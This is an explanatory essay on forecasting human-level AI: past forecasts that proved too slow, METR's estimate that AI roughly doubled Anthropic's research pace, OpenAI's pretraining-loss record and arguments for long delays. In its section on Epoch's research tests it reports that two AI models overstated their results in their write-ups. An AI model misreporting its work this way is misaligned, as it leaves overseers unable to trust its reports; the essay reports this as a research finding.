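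The 2054 date for solving a hard mathematical problem is also hard to reconcile with the previous survey, in 2023, whose respondents expected HLMI seven years earlier, by 2047. HLMI would do every task better than human workers, including solving such problems, so it can't arrive before machines can solve them. The two surveys had different respondents, and views may have changed in between. Still, researchers seem to give later dates for a particular difficult task than for all tasks together, much as they do for occupations.

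Several other forecasts in Todd's comparison were also too low:

- *FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems.* Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- *LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.* He expected 23% by the end of 2026. AI reached 53% a year early.
- *Revenue.* Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They were earning $100 billion by July.

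AI had nearly reached one of the LEAP panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the 2026 survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success would be those that take a human 3.4 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours three days before it closed.

Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace between the old and the new. He also compared gains in percentage points instead of ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the success rate, so it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20% rather than 10% to 12%.

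Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or total output by now. Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, their own scenario of rapid progress, and found that reality had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, their estimate was about 75%. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks public predictions, and four of the five it has settled were wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger is tiny and picks the boldest claims, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

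Researchers have misjudged the timing of AI milestones in both directions within a few years. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Yet for 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, respondents to the newer surveys predicted later dates than the 2016 group had, even though AI was improving quickly.

The LEAP panel's rating of the likely impact of AI by 2040 rose only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The panel uses a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The spring survey closed four months before the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

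### From two years ahead to two hundred

If forecasts of AI have been too slow, forecasters should probably raise their odds of human-level AI arriving in the next few decades, but not necessarily their odds for later dates. For example, someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2040 because mathematics of this kind seemed 30 years away no longer has that reason for the estimate.

But the recent misses, a dozen in 18 months, are closer to one surprise than to twelve, because the same surge in progress lay behind the test scores, the revenue and the theorems. The misses also mostly concern things that are easy to score. Developers can train AI on problems where a computer can check the answer. That may be why progress in mathematics and programming outpaced forecasts, but it doesn't apply to work such as managing a hospital.

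Nobody has a track record of forecasting 60 to 200 years ahead. Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on political and economic questions that usually resolved within about a year. Michie's poll is one of the few that anyone can check after half a century, but it is a single poll of 67 people.

Past errors can at least be used to test the newer forecasts. Simon predicted 20 years, and 61 have already passed without his forecast coming true, about three times as long. If the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023 also triple, it will arrive in 2095, too late for the 60-year horizon but well within the 120-year one. If the 93 years they gave for FAOL triple, it will arrive in 2302, well after the 200-year horizon.

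## Whether the AI of 2026 has shortened the wait to years

Tripling an old forecast makes sense only if research continues at roughly its old pace. Some forecasters now expect it to speed up, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and can do more of it as they improve. If those forecasters are right, even the 60-year estimate is far too long.

The wait depends more on whether the pace of progress keeps rising than on today's pace. Suppose human-level AI needs another 100 years of work at the pace of the early 2020s. If the pace has since doubled and now stays constant, the work would take 50 years. If the pace instead continues to double every ten years, the work would take about 22 years, and if it doubles every year, about five.

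### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR inspect its research between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about 15 interviews and review internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

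METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. This index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

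METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The public has to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. None of this suggests that the estimate is dishonest.

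The estimated speed-up may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, a caveat from METR itself that Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Messier tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much.

Even so, METR thought Anthropic had been too cautious in describing its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

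### From double the pace to a superhuman researcher

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate, without having seen the redacted evidence:

1. Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
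2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labor. Researchers then have to do four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough answer is about ten times.

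This is as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every calendar day. The company's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

Conversely, someone who finds a tenfold gain in labor hard to believe has a reason to doubt that AI doubled the pace. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. A twofold gain is far below tenfold, but it is only Kwa's lower limit and applies to an earlier quarter.

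The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made larger changes to its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, if it caused 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

Their main forecast is for a *superhuman AI researcher*, which they define by what a company would choose. The company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They estimated the date in several ways:

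| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
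| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That AI would come close to human-level AI, if human level is defined by intellectual tasks.

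The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all extrapolate from roughly the past year. The last method also relies on runs to which the model had given very low probability, and the group reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. In a typical run of this kind, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. So far, tests of AI doing research don't support that.

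Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks progress is speeding up, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. His reason for caution, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates make a large difference to when things happen. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

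### One speed-up or the start of many

Anthropic's faster progress could have an ordinary explanation. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the blogger Nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models also roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't good enough then to have caused that speedup. The rate for Anthropic's models doubled only in late 2025, so they may have gotten the same boost later.

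On that reading, each company has sped up once, and there is no reason to expect another doubling. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this well, since much of the industry sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits too, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Another possibility is that the change was a single jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone would be consistent with this explanation but that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that they match a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. So a jump can explain part of the change, but probably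 not all of it.

None of these explanations rules out help from AI. METR saw data that might distinguish between them, and still concluded that AI was the main cause of the current pace. But one year of AI speeding up research doesn't show that the effect will compound. One reason it might not, according to Davidson, is that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so researchers would have to wait for more computing power to discover them.

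### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a record of its models' *pretraining loss*. This is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's proposal for limits, and it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that learning to predict text produces most of the intelligence that other training methods then put to use.

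OpenAI measured this log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely options. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a score of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

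Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

The factor of seven is so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model that scored 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.23 in a little under four years, or about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is only about two and a half times that average.

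gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests what may have happened. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, in a model from around March 2026. It then had spare computing power with which to train larger models in quick succession. This would produce a sudden drop in loss without much help from AI, and the fast decline would end once OpenAI had caught up.

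The record also has technical weaknesses. It is based on a small amount of text, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during the period, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Two broader capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model that predicts text better may gain less from reasoning at length. If so, the fall in loss is real but overstates how much more the finished systems can do.

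### Where AI research still depends on people

Google DeepMind's figures don't show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organization.

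A month later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers any AI that helps scientists design, train or debug its successors. AI could be a major part of that work without yet making it measurably faster, so the remark doesn't strictly contradict the October finding. But where the two seem to differ, a company's internal index is probably better evidence than its chief executive's remarks.

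Direct tests of research ability are the best reason to doubt that AI will take over research next year. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

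In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the pattern matches Epoch's test. In both, agents could run the experiments but didn't produce research that experts would accept.

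Epoch also tried to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models did not yet perform well enough on 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports the same result from a second round in November. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor did.

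GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So the index misses something important about real work. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of that index, and scores on it could keep rising while whatever it misses improves much more slowly.

Despite these failures, AI can still speed up research, because a tool can save a researcher a lot of time without being able to replace the researcher. But the failures limit the speed-up. Suppose AI does all the engineering instantly, but choosing questions and judging results, which make up a fifth of a researcher's work, take as long as before. The researcher can then work at most five times as fast. In Cotra's model, algorithms would improve √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. At the growth rates Epoch measured for 2020 to 2025, overall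 progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. A larger gain would require AI that is also good at the judging.

### Abilities that AI may lack

The usual argument for a long wait has three premises: AI lacks some ability that human-level work requires, present methods won't supply it, and finding a method that does will take a very long time.

Learning on the job is a good candidate for the missing ability. A new employee improves over months by making mistakes and remembering what worked. Most AI systems stop learning when training ends and can then only read notes about earlier attempts. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, a method that would fail however good the instructions were.

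The second premise is harder to establish. Developers might get around the problem by often retraining models on records of the models' own work. Every copy could then learn from what any copy had done, which human employees can't do. Patel seems to have become more optimistic since, as Mowshowitz reports that he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Judging what matters may be the harder problem. In Epoch's tests, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review itself won't reliably fix this. Such judgments also take much longer to check than a proof, which a computer can verify in minutes. Experts often disagree even years later about whether a research program was worth starting.

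But people acquire this kind of judgment from the few projects they see in a career, so it can't require an impossible amount of experience. A machine would need to learn as efficiently as a person or learn from far more projects. Neither looks likely to take more than 60 years if thousands of researchers keep working on it, though nobody can predict a date from existing trends.

Robotics is behind the rest of AI partly because there is no record of movements as large as the internet's store of text to learn from. A language model might train on ten trillion words, which would take a person about 80,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. If robots need about that many years of experience, 10,000 of them could collect it in eight years. Building and maintaining that many robots is expensive, but the delay is decades at most.

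The data also have to be of the right kind. Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of human hands, because video leaves out touch. Physical skills have also taken a long time to become reliable. A Stanford University robot car drove 132 miles across a desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. Slow progress on physical skills could delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but not AI that does only intellectual work.

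### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why change could be slow even if AI lacked no ability. They distinguish three stages: advances in AI methods, the building of products with those methods, and the slower process of people and organizations learning to use the products. Even if methods improve quickly, the later stages go only as fast as human institutions can adapt.

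One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's tests, but a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictions relied on doctors having already noticed the problem. Nobody discovered how poorly the program worked until hospitals had used it.

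This argument applies to when human-level AI first exists as well as to how fast it spreads, because AI may need experience in real jobs to become good at them. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, developers will also be slow to get the information they need to improve it. The AI industry could avoid this delay only for work it can test in-house, such as writing software and doing AI research, which is where progress has been fastest.

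Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at everything. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance, not the forecaster's intelligence, limits accuracy there. Most definitions of superintelligence require AI to beat humans by a wide margin in practically every field, not all of them, so an exception for forecasting wouldn't rule it out.

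Slow adoption alone doesn't imply a wait of more than 60 years for human-level AI. That conclusion also requires assuming that most of the abilities AI still lacks can be learned only in slow-moving institutions, and that those institutions won't speed up even when AI saves them a lot of money.

### Ten steps that all have to succeed

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders divided the path to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less into ten events. They gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

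| Event by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
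| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4%.

Critics object that the steps are correlated. If AI can invent better algorithms, for example, it can probably also make itself cheaper to run. If ten hypothetical steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, all ten succeed 0.6% of the time. If each step instead has a 90% chance in half of possible futures and a 30% chance in the other half, its overall chance is still 60%, but all ten succeed about 17% of the time.

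Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. That method is correct, but it's very hard to apply in one's head. A forecaster who has imagined three successes should usually become much more optimistic about the fourth, and people tend to adjust too little.

Since 2023 the software steps have gone better than the paper expected. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, which makes the paper's 60% estimate for the algorithms look low. But AI still doesn't learn on the job as people do, and robots still can't do most physical work. Regulation is also more likely to delay AI now that AI companies themselves are asking for limits. Even if the first three steps were certain, the paper's estimates for the other seven would multiply to about 10%. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is likely by 2043 therefore has to reject several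 of the later estimates or leave out some of the steps. AI that does only intellectual work, for example, doesn't need robots and may not need enormous growth in chips and power.

The method gives a much higher chance over a longer period, because most of these failures are delays. If each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of succeeding by some later date, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%. At 98% each, it is 82%. A tiny chance of human-level AI by 2043 is therefore consistent with its being likely by 2146.

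### What it would take to wait past 2086

If AI research stayed at double its old pace, human-level AI would be more than 60 years away only if it needed over 120 years of work at the old pace. That is hard to believe given what AI can already do. A long wait is much more plausible if research slows sharply. If the boom ended in 2030 and research then moved at a tenth of its old pace, the next 56 years would bring less progress than six years did at the old pace, so AI could come quite close to human level by 2030 and still not reach it by 2086.

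The pace would fall that far only if the speed-up from AI were a one-off, improvements in chip prices and algorithms slowed sharply after spending on computing power reached its limit, and the remaining abilities needed new ideas that neither people nor the AI of 2030 could find in half a century. The last condition is the least likely, because AI at that level would be available as a research assistant for the whole period. But the conditions are correlated, as the steps to AI are. If judgment turned out to be very hard to automate, AI could neither reach human level nor do the research needed to get there.

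Even without these technical problems, a long halt in AI development or a collapse of civilization could push the date past 2086. If human-level AI must also do physical jobs, a few that robots never fully master could have the same effect.
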